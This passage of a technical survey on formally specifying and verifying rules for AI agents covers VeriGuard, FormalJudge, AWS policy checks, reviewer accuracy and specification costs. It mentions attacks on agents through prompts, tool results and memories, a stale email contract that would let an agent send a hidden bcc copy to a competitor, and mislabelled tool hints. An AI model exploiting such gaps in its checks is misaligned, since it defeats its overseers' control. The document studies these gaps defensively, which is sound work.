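Increasingly, a language model drafts the rules and a person reviews them. For SOTERIA, He and colleagues worked this way, and AWS's service supports it too. The service shows each rule in structured English for reviewers who don't read logic. It produces this text from fixed templates because a language model might paraphrase the rule incorrectly. Long documents are a harder problem. When An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, more than most reviewers could check carefully.

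A model can also write a new specification for each task. This suits one-off requests, but there is usually no time for anyone to review the specification.

Finally, software can infer rules from past behaviour, as Greenlight does with logs of tool calls. Ammons, Bodík and Larus explored the idea in *Mining Specifications* in 2002. But if managers must approve every payment above $10,000 and have consistently done so only above $25,000, a program might infer that smaller payments don't need approval and allow further violations.

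### VeriGuard: a model writes the code and its contract

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write each rule in two forms. From a request in English, it writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes preconditions and postconditions for that function. For the payment rule, the function might be:

```
def allow(amount, approved):
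    return amount < 10000 or approved
```

The postcondition would be:

result ⇒ amount < 10,000 ∨ approved

The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, for example what counts as a large payment. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself. Next, it generates tests and revises the function until they pass. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove:

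{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the preconditions hold before the function *p* runs, the postconditions hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again. Once the agent is running, the function checks each action, and a language model supplies its arguments.

The proof would fail if the function ignored *approved*. But if the model wrongly put the limit at $100,000 in both the function and the postcondition, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking the constraints by hand.

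VeriGuard stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench, which targets agents through prompts, tool results and stored memories. Without a defence, about half or more of the attacks succeeded on average against each of four models. A simpler guardrail that gave a language model the same information and asked for a verdict also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, 57 to 85 percent compared with 40 to 68 percent under the guardrail.

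This advantage may have little to do with formal rules. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a version of VeriGuard that only blocked the offending action completed 38 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than the guardrail. Completion rose to 63 percent when VeriGuard stopped only the suspicious tool call, told the agent which rule it had broken and let it plan again. Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time and report that the attacks stopped before they added formal verification. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many mistakes the proofs caught.

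### FormalJudge: a new specification for each task

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's work after the agent has finished. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions. Ordinary code answers the questions it can from structured tool results, and the model answers the rest from the trace. The model then writes a Dafny specification that combines the answers, and Z3 determines whether the agent complied.

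In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget. The rule about dates is:

flying ⇒ checkin ≥ arrival

Since 15 March is before 16 March, the formula is false and FormalJudge correctly rejects the booking. But the formula is too permissive. The user asked for the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival, and the formula would also accept a hotel from 20 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for four nights. It should use "=" instead of "≥". The one booking in the example doesn't reveal the mistake, because both versions reject it.

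FormalJudge's verdicts on seven agent models were correct 64 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the agent and the benchmark, when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the specifications. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6 percent over asking a language model for a verdict directly. They counted a verdict as correct if it agreed with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If these models share a misreading of a request, a verdict based on a specification with the same misreading counts as correct.

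Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks a request down wrongly or extracts the wrong facts. They credit formal proof for the improvement over a judge that writes Python scripts. But once the facts are extracted, the check mostly compares known values, and a Python script with the same formula would give the same answer. Much of the improvement probably comes from splitting the request into small questions.

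### How accurate the translations are

Older language models usually produced formal text that was valid but had the wrong meaning. The Planetarium benchmark tests translation from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid 96.1 percent of the time but semantically correct only 24.8 percent, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 percent. Dantas and colleagues cite these results as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe.

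Work from 2026 reports much lower error rates, though for smaller pieces of text. Wang, Huang and colleagues found 36 errors in the 1,460 conditions a model wrote for workflow steps, a rate of about 2.5 percent. In Yu and colleagues' study, at least 6 (about 7 percent) of the 91 airline rules a frontier model produced were faulty.

Small error rates add up over a whole policy. If each formula has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a set of 40, about the size of SOTERIA's largest, has only about a 36 percent chance of being entirely correct (0.975^40). Nearly all the errors in the workflow conditions made a condition too permissive, so they would not have caused refusals that might have alerted someone.

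### Soundness and coverage in AWS's checks

An and colleagues separate the translation of a policy, which happens once and which people can review, from the translation of each answer. By default, three language models translate an answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*, and the service gives a verdict only if a solver finds that all three translations agree. With *M* for the formalised policy, the answer is valid if:

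M ∧ P ⊨ C

The conclusion must be true in every case where the policy and the premises are true. This is stricter than checking whether the policy, premises and conclusion can all be true together. That weaker check approved an old booking under the one-way 24-hour rule.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, each worth $1 and costing $0.60, but the discount is then at most 25 percent. The total is subject to 10 percent tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers no. Without credits, the answer is right:

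(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = 35.75

With 15 credits, which cost $9, the visitor can get in:

(37.50 × 0.75 + 10 − 15 + 9) × 1.10 ≈ 35.34

The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

An and colleagues then tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each three times with rules nobody had reviewed. The table compares the service with a language model acting as judge. The last column is calculated from their counts.

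| Method | Soundness | Valid answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| AWS, at least two agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

Soundness here has an unusual definition:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

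A service that approved nothing would have 100 percent soundness. When all three translations agreed, 10 of AWS's 179 approvals were wrong, so an approved answer had a 5.6 percent chance of being wrong, not 0.6 percent. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4 percent because the service failed to approve many valid answers.

An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in regulated industries, where a wrong approval does more harm than a refusal. The chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. Three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent on policies from six businesses. But the service judged the revised answers, so this figure doesn't show how many were right.

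Human review also helped. For the Ryanair policy, several person-hours of review raised the share of valid answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 18 invalid answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 percent.

### Whether people can judge formal rules

Human review depends on whether reviewers can tell a good rule from a bad one. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid, each with a rule for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether obeying the rule guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or was impossible. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions over time, and appeared as formulas, English text or decision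 trees.

Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing among three answers. Many preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. They also tended to accept rules, and when a rule allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

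Training did not solve the problem in a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*. Accuracy averaged 65 percent, and neither active learning nor feedback made a significant difference.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which the "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) operators in the email archiving rule come from. They asked people to translate between English and the logic in both directions, using questions developed from an earlier round with 90 students. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

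| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to logic | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Logic to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

All of them had some experience with the logic. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". In simplified form, the payment rule should be:

G(LargePay → Approved)

Without the G, the rule covers only the first step, so an agent that begins by looking up an invoice satisfies the rule no matter what it pays afterwards. Many participants also misread the operator U ("until"). The formula ¬LargePay U Approved forbids large payments until approval and also requires the approval to happen eventually, so a session with no payments and no approvals would break the rule. About half of the 57 students missed the second requirement.

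Greenman and colleagues note that the participants might have made fewer errors if they could have tested what their formulas meant. Reviewers may do better if they see what a rule allows instead of the rule itself. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes the requests a cloud access policy permits. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39 to 93 percent on the hardest sub-task of reviewing policy changes. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explain such policies fluently but cannot work out precisely what the policies allow.

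### Testing the payment rule

Several checks can expose a bad formula without anyone having to read it. Suppose the draft of the payment rule has one of these faults:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The limit is $100,000 | A $50,000 payment needs no approval |
| Manager(a.by) is missing | Any employee can approve |
| The payment tool counts in thousands of dollars | The limit is really $10 million |
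| The rule treats each payment separately | Two payments of $6,000 need no approval |

Even the careful formula near the beginning allows the split payment.

If the company also required the agent to pay utility bills on arrival, without approval, a consistency check would find a conflict, because both rules would apply to a $12,000 electricity bill. But the check misses all four faults in the table because none of them creates a contradiction.

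A vacuity check tests whether a rule ever applies. Here, the solver searches for a payment of at least 10,000 that the tool would accept. If the tool counts in thousands and accepts at most 5,000, no such payment exists, so every trace satisfies the rule and the check exposes the wrong unit. It would also have exposed the PocketFlow rule about an empty list. It doesn't catch the $100,000 limit, because the rule still applies to some payments. Nor does it catch the missing manager or the split payment.

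Mutation means deliberately breaking the system to check whether it then violates the rule. An engineer could change the payment workflow so that an ordinary employee approves payments. If the workflow still satisfies the rule, the rule lacks the manager condition. Removing the approval step for a $20,000 payment would also expose the wrong limit, but removing it for a $200,000 payment would not. Mutation finds the split payment only if someone thinks to build a workflow that splits payments. An and colleagues created many of their invalid test answers similarly, by removing conditions or reversing claims, and they caution that such changes may not resemble the mistakes language models actually make.

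Another option is to have a solver generate example payments and ask someone from finance whether each should go through. A $50,000 payment without approval would show that the limit is wrong, and a payment approved by an intern would show that the formula doesn't require a manager's approval. AWS's service can generate such cases from the formalised policy. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example behaviours for STL formulas, which helped even the paper's own logicians correct their formulas. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a language model supplies the examples and a solver compares them with the formula. Using a model saves the expert's time, but a model that misunderstood "large" in the rule may make the same mistake in its examples.

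Generated examples usually vary only what the formula mentions. The payment rule has no running total, so nothing in it would lead a generator to produce two $6,000 payments to the same supplier. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study readily accepted bad rules, so the expert may also approve a bad example.

Independent translations can reveal a mistake that only one translator made. Two models formalise the sentence separately, and a solver looks for a payment *p* on which they differ:

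allow₁(p) ≠ allow₂(p)

If one model wrote a limit of $10,000 and the other $100,000, the solver might return an unapproved payment of $50,000. Comparing the models' versions also helps expose ambiguity, since models that have to guess the limit may guess differently. But the models can agree and be wrong, and both are likely to overlook split payments. In AWS's test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Some of those 10 may have come from errors in the policy rules, which all three translations shared.

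*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method identifies which step went wrong and tries to repair it. The paper tests the method on two Texas legal codes. Agreement between the formulas is some evidence of a correct translation, but the method can miss an omission in the first step. Suppose the rule is "a manager must approve large payments" and the first formula leaves out the manager. The English version becomes "someone must approve large payments", and the second formula will probably match the first.

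All of these checks are likely to miss the split payment, and a replay of recorded calls can miss it too, as with the split refund. The most reliable safeguard is probably to involve someone who knows how people get around payment limits.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how certain a finding is, to assess the evidence for specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Of the 38 studies in the review, they judged 6 to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high one. The other 6 made no empirical claim about verification to rate.

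The review has weaknesses. The search took ten days in May 2026, and a single reviewer selected the studies. Three of the review's authors later screened a repeated search independently and largely agreed with one another. Dantas and colleagues did not keep individual records of the studies they excluded after reading the full text, so outsiders cannot check those decisions. Another search, up to 30 August 2026, found four more studies, which Dantas and colleagues cite as supporting evidence but did not include in the review.

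A low rating doesn't mean the methods fail. The Planetarium figures come from planning problems and older models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would mistranslate a payment policy. Measuring that would require policies from many companies, with formal versions that experts had agreed on. An and colleagues' Ryanair study tested a real company policy before and after human review, but it covered one document and 62 test cases.

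## What a specification costs per tool and per task domain

An and colleagues spent several person-hours reviewing the Ryanair policy, and He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark on SOTERIA's rules. Other work on verifying agents rarely reports working time. Moon and Varshney counted tokens instead, and AWS has given no general estimate for Greenlight. There seem to be no published figures for the hours needed per tool contract or for a year of upkeep.

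*please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this gap leads some designers to underestimate the work proofs take and plan more than they can complete, while others overestimate it and leave out proofs that would be worth doing. Until someone measures this work, estimates have to rest on assumptions, but they can still show which parts of it matter most.

### A formula and a worked example

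Suppose an organisation has *T* tools and *D* task domains. Its working hours in the first year are roughly:

W = T·w_tool + D·w_domain

V = T·v_tool + D·v_domain

C = (1 + q·f)·(W + V) + P + B

*W* is the time spent writing tool contracts and domain rules, and *V* the time spent reviewing them. The organisation updates its specifications *q* times a year, and each update affects a share *f* of them. The formula assumes that revising a specification takes as long as writing and reviewing it did the first time. *P* is proof and solver work, and *B* is the time employees spend on legitimate tasks that the checks wrongly blocked.

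A hypothetical company has 40 tools and three task domains. All the hours below are assumptions. A language model drafts each tool contract, one person spends two hours correcting it, and another spends an hour reviewing it. Each domain has 30 rules, which is within the range of SOTERIA's three benchmarks. Each rule takes an hour to write and two to review, because the reviewer has to ask the business what phrases like "large payments" mean. A tenth of the contracts and rules change every quarter. Proof and solver work takes 40 hours a year. The agents handle 50,000 tasks a year, the checks wrongly block 1 percent of them, and an employee needs six minutes to resolve each wrongly blocked task.

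| Cost | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tool contracts | 40 × 2 | 80 |
| Writing domain rules | 3 × 30 | 90 |
| Review | 40 × 1 + 3 × 60 | 220 |
| Upkeep | 4 × 0.1 × (80 + 90 + 220) | 156 |
| Proof and solver work | assumed | 40 |
| Wrongly blocked tasks | 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 50 |
| Total | | 636 |

Review is the largest item. It takes 308 hours, almost half of the total, and 88 of those hours are part of upkeep. The domain rules take 378 hours and the tool contracts 168, both including upkeep. In the second year the company doesn't repeat the first round of writing and review, so the total drops to 246 hours, nearly two thirds of which is upkeep.

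Different assumptions would change the order. With the same three domains, an organisation with more than 90 tools would spend more on contracts than on rules. The formula also treats tools and domains as independent, which they are not. When the airline in the earlier example added a tool for paid upgrades, somebody had to recheck the rules on cabin changes. If each of the year's 16 tool changes meant rereading one domain's 30 rules at five minutes per rule, the company would need another 40 hours a year.

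The cost of blocked work grows with the number of tasks, so it can exceed all the other costs. At Bice's airline, with 100,000 booking changes a day, the same 1 percent error rate would take up 100 hours of staff time daily. Within six days, that would exceed a full year of all the other costs in the table. A busy company should therefore spend much more on review than this example allows, at least on finding rules that block too much.

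Proof work can also grow with use. *please measure verification burden* separates proofs that are done once, such as a proof about an operating system module, from those that need new computation continually. A proof about an agent framework belongs to the first group, and SOTERIA's plans for each request belong to the second. On the airline tasks, SOTERIA added about $0.09 per task for GPT-5.4-mini and $0.48 for Opus 4.6. At 50,000 tasks a year, that comes to $4,700 or $23,900 annually. At an assumed $100 per working hour, the higher figure equals 239 hours, more than the 220 hours of initial review.

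### Sharing contracts between organisations

Many organisations use the same tools for email, files and payments. Suppose ten of them use the same 40 tools and divide the work on contracts, including upkeep, equally. Each then spends about 17 hours on contracts instead of 168, and its total falls from 636 to 485 hours, or by 24 percent. Adding more organisations hardly helps, because the total would fall by only 26 percent even if the contracts took no time.

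The organisations also have to trust one another's reviews. If they share only the writing and each reviews every contract itself, each organisation's total is 535 hours.

Domain rules are harder to share, but sharing them saves more time. If the ten organisations are mortgage lenders and one of their three domains consists entirely of government rules, sharing that domain saves each of them 113 hours. Sharing the contracts as well would bring the total down to 371 hours. Microsoft's driver rules were an extreme case, since one set served everyone who wrote to the same interface.

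### What proofs used to cost

The example's figure for proof work would have been far too low a few years ago. The classic case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose developers completed a proof of its correctness in 2009. They put the effort at about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives "twenty years", which is probably the same figure with person-years mistaken for calendar years.

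A proof about a 1,000-line gateway for tool calls would take about 2,150 hours at seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, more than three times the total in the table. A gateway is probably easier to verify than a kernel, but at anything close to that rate, the proof would take up most of the budget, and few companies would consider it for an agent that issues refunds.

Language models have cut the time sharply. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that controls how a program may share access to data. Sergey produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The models repaired proofs and handled routine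 cases, but Sergey still had to find new proof strategies. The time saved is uncertain because nobody did the same work without AI.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports on moving a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks with coding agents working in parallel. The original compiler, CompCert, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. The jobs were different, though, because the agents could start from a finished compiler with its specification and proof.

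Proofs have not become shorter. *SafeJIT* (2026) verified an engine that compiles programs as they run, for two types of processor. The proofs take about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or 75 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio was 45 in an early version and rose as the engine gained optimisations. No ordinary project could afford the labour if people had to write and read all of this.

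### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

The largest example so far comes from Google DeepMind. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that the company's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptography of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The verification took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri say this task has historically taken expert teams years.

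People and language models first translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. They then proved that the protocol has the specified properties and that the compiled code implements the protocol. Because the proof is about the compiled program rather than its source code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

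Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the compiled code. ETV Bharat likewise reports over six million lines, but the summary of DeepMind's own announcement gives "over three million". The figures may count different parts of the work. The effort of specification depends more on the size of the trusted part. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 percent of 6.5 million, and Lean's checker verifies the rest.

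To test the specifications, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure. This is the mutation test from the payment example, applied to real bugs in a real system. The specifications were therefore strong enough to exclude these two bugs, but they may not exclude every important one.

The proof does not cover the rest of the Signal app. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages. Libnanews adds that the proof represents low-level cryptographic components by contracts and assumptions. A proof about an agent's plan represents the agent's tools in much the same way, but its assumptions may be about a payment provider's web service, which is far less well understood than a standard cipher.

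DeepMind verified part of the Signal protocol in four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster. Without the number of people and the price of the computation, nobody can work out how much cheaper the proof was per line than seL4's.

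Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications." At seL4, the most abstract specification took about four person-months, around 2 percent of the 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have drawn the line between specification and proof differently. Still, the specification's share of the effort seems to have risen from a small fraction to more than half, mainly because the proofs took much less work.

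Specification could take an even larger share of the work for an agent. In the worked example, writing, reviewing and maintaining the specification account for 86 percent of the hours, and eliminating the proof work would lower the total by only 6 percent. Signal has published technical documents written by cryptographers, yet specifying it still took most of the team's effort. A refund manual is shorter, but it wasn't written to be as precise.

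### What people still have to read

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that once proof checking is nearly free, the amount anyone can verify is limited by the review of specifications, which is scarce, expert and unrewarded work. One of its examples is a machine-checked proof that a problem underlying some of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers is "NP-hard", but the proof uses its own definition of the term. A proof checker can confirm that the result follows from that definition, but a person has to judge whether the definition matches the usual one.

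Some recent projects have kept the part that needs human review small. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs that check the answers of solvers such as Z3, so users don't have to trust the solver. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle (another proof assistant) and verified Rust. People have to review about 5,100 lines of specification, one for every 26 that the agents wrote. A separate tool searches the agents' work for shortcuts such as *sorry*, a command that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof.

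Even a small share can take many hours to review. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 51 hours to read 5,100 lines and 260 hours to read the 26,000 lines in the Signal project.

According to *Pre-QED* (2026), OSS-Verify avoids writing a specification by reusing fuzz harnesses that developers already have. A fuzz harness is a program that feeds a software library large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem about how the library behaves for all inputs within set limits. The proofs run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq and need almost no manual review. But each proof covers only the calls that its harness makes, and *Pre-QED* questions whether programs written for testing are a good basis for verification.

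An agent's developers could try the same thing with the tests they already have for each tool. This would make the contracts easier to write, but they would be only about as complete as the tests. A test suite for Send probably checks that an email arrives, but may not check that nobody else receives it.

### What a tool's description already contains

Most agents now receive some information about their tools in a standard form, and a contract could build on it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. *FM Meets AI*, by Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, describes the connection as a typed interface whose methods the agent can call. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers.

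For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. The 2025 versions of the protocol also allow an output schema and four hints about the tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world.

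For the email agent's Send tool, these fields cover part of a contract:

| Condition | Where the description can state it |
|---|---|
| The address is well formed | Input schema |
| The text is not empty | Input schema |
| The result contains a message number | Output schema |
| Calling Send changes something | Hint |
| The message went to that address and no other | Ordinary language only |

The schemas are exact, so a program can check arguments and results against them. But they describe the form of the data, not what the tool did. If Send delivers an email to the wrong person and returns a valid message number, the result still fits the output schema.

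A hint is weaker than a schema because nothing connects it to the tool's code. The server's developer sets it, and a careless or malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires connecting software to treat hints as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Even an accurate hint is too coarse for a proof. A hint that a tool may destroy something doesn't identify which records a call deletes or under what conditions, so a verifier cannot work out the state of the database after the call.

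Hints can still save some work. *Agentproof*'s stricter approval check needs a list of sensitive tools, and a developer could start with every tool that lacks a read-only hint. A mistake would then usually cause an unnecessary approval, unless someone had wrongly marked a dangerous tool as read-only.

The missing conditions must come from elsewhere, such as the model-drafted contracts that He and colleagues checked by hand. A tool's publisher would be better placed to write the contract, since it knows what the code does, and could publish it next to the schemas in a language that a solver can read. Customers could then also share as in the earlier example without any arrangement between them. However, the publisher would have to keep the contract correct, and customers would still need a reason to believe it, such as a proof about the tool's code or regular tests against it.

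Fuller specifications also take more time and effort. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether language models can fix software bugs and prove the fixes correct, compares several specifications of the same one-line fix. Dafny-style tools differ, but in this paper the solver took 3.5 seconds with a narrow specification that described only the object the fix changes, and 19.9 seconds with one that also covered permissions and both ways of leaving the code. The fuller specification was harder to write, and its audit needed 20 candidate implementations, compared with nine for the narrow one. It was also harder to satisfy with an incorrect fix.

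If the solver runs once after each change to a tool, twenty seconds matters little compared with the extra time for writing and auditing. If a thorough contract took six hours instead of three, the contracts in the worked example would take 336 hours, almost as long as the domain rules.

### Proofs that stop working

A proof can fail even when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. Ochem had proved some memory-copying code correct seven years earlier, but some of the proofs failed when he ran AdaCore's latest prover on the same code.

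Such provers use rules of thumb to search for a proof, and a new version may search in a different order. Many proofs become easier to find and a few harder. Users usually repair the failures by running the prover, finding the failed checks, allowing more time, and adding assertions (intermediate facts that guide the search). Ochem expected this to take several days, so he kept postponing it.

He then gave the task to an AI agent, which finished it in about an hour after a few general hints. He also asked it to simplify the proofs, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 to 120 seconds. Much of each session was spent running the prover rather than the language model. This is one case, reported by an executive of the company that sells the prover, and the code already contained detailed specifications and assertions. But this kind of work suits an agent well, because after every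 attempt the prover shows exactly which checks still fail.

Developers can also limit the damage in advance. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* points out that most proofs mix facts essential to correctness with facts about how the code is arranged, so a harmless rearrangement can break them. Galois recommends keeping the two kinds of fact separate and having tools search for a repair only near the change. Similarly, *SafeJIT*'s developers compile each code generator as a separate function, so when one changes, Lean mostly has to recheck only that function's proof.

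### Specifications that go out of date

A change to a tool can do more harm than a change to the prover, because the old proof may still succeed. Suppose the supplier of the email tool adds an optional *bcc* field, which sends a hidden copy to another address. The approval rule checks *c.to* and *c.text* but not *c.bcc*, so the agent can get approval for a message to a colleague, send a hidden copy to a competitor, and still pass every check.

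If the company stores the input schema that its reviewers saw, a simple program could compare the current schema with it and block the tool until somebody has reviewed the new field. The program needs to run often, because an MCP server can change its tools while an agent is connected.

Other changes don't alter the schema. Suppose Send used to return a message number once the email had been delivered, and now returns one as soon as the email is queued. The contract's postcondition, that the message went to the address, is no longer true when the call returns. A plan that immediately archives the email as "delivered" would still pass verification. SOTERIA's runtime check of postconditions helps only if the result distinguishes a queued email from a delivered one. Here Send returns a message number either way, so the company would have to check the recipient's mailbox or run regular tests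 with an address of its own.

An agent cannot repair these faults as easily as it can repair Ochem's proofs. A language model can propose a new contract, but no prover can check whether the contract matches the supplier's service or whether the company wants to allow hidden copies. A reviewer has to answer those questions, which is why revising a specification in the worked example takes as much work as writing it.

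The total depends heavily on how often tools change, and the example's rate of 10 percent a quarter is a guess. At 30 percent, upkeep would rise from 156 to 468 hours a year, more than the 390 hours for initial writing and review. A company could reduce upkeep by staying on a fixed version of a tool, where the supplier allows it, and by giving agents narrow wrappers with only the fields they need. A wrapper for Send without a *bcc* field would not need a new review if the supplier added that field to Send.

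### Making the verifiers easier to use

Before a proof can begin, someone has to choose a verifier, install it and learn its commands. Beyer and colleagues have tried to spare AI agents this work. They maintain FM-Tools, a catalogue of formal-methods software, and have written four "skills" for it, which are instruction files that an agent such as Claude Code loads when it needs them. With these, the agent can look up more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators, choose one by its results in annual competitions, run it in an isolated container, and write code in the form the tool accepts.

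In one trial, a user asked whether a C program handled memory safely. Without the skills, the agent looked for an installed verifier, found none, and ran some tests built into the compiler. With the skills, it recognised that the program used linked lists, looked up which verifier had ranked first in that category, and ran it. Both answers were correct, but tests cannot rule out memory errors in cases they do not cover.

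Beyer and colleagues measured costs in two of their five trials. Finding out who maintains a verifier cost $0.18 without the skills and $0.093 with them. The cost of a literature search on test generators fell from $0.61 to $0.45. In both trials the agent read less text because it could look information up instead of searching for it. Neither trial involved verifying anything. Beyer and colleagues used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and don't claim that the skills always reduce token use.

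The larger benefit is probably the saved setup time, which was not measured. In the worked example, this would reduce only the 40 hours of proof and solver work. The skills are for C and Java programs and logical formulas, so they could help a company verify the code of a tool or a monitor, but not the company's refund policy.

In another trial, a user had the agent write and check a Java program. Without the skills, the agent first wrote a separate Dafny program, and it verified the Java code only after a correction from the user and several attempts. With the skills, it wrote Java that the verifier could handle from the start. Beyer and colleagues concluded that such guidance helps most before the agent writes any code. In both cases, the agent also chose the conditions that the program had to meet, so a person would still have to decide whether they were the right ones.
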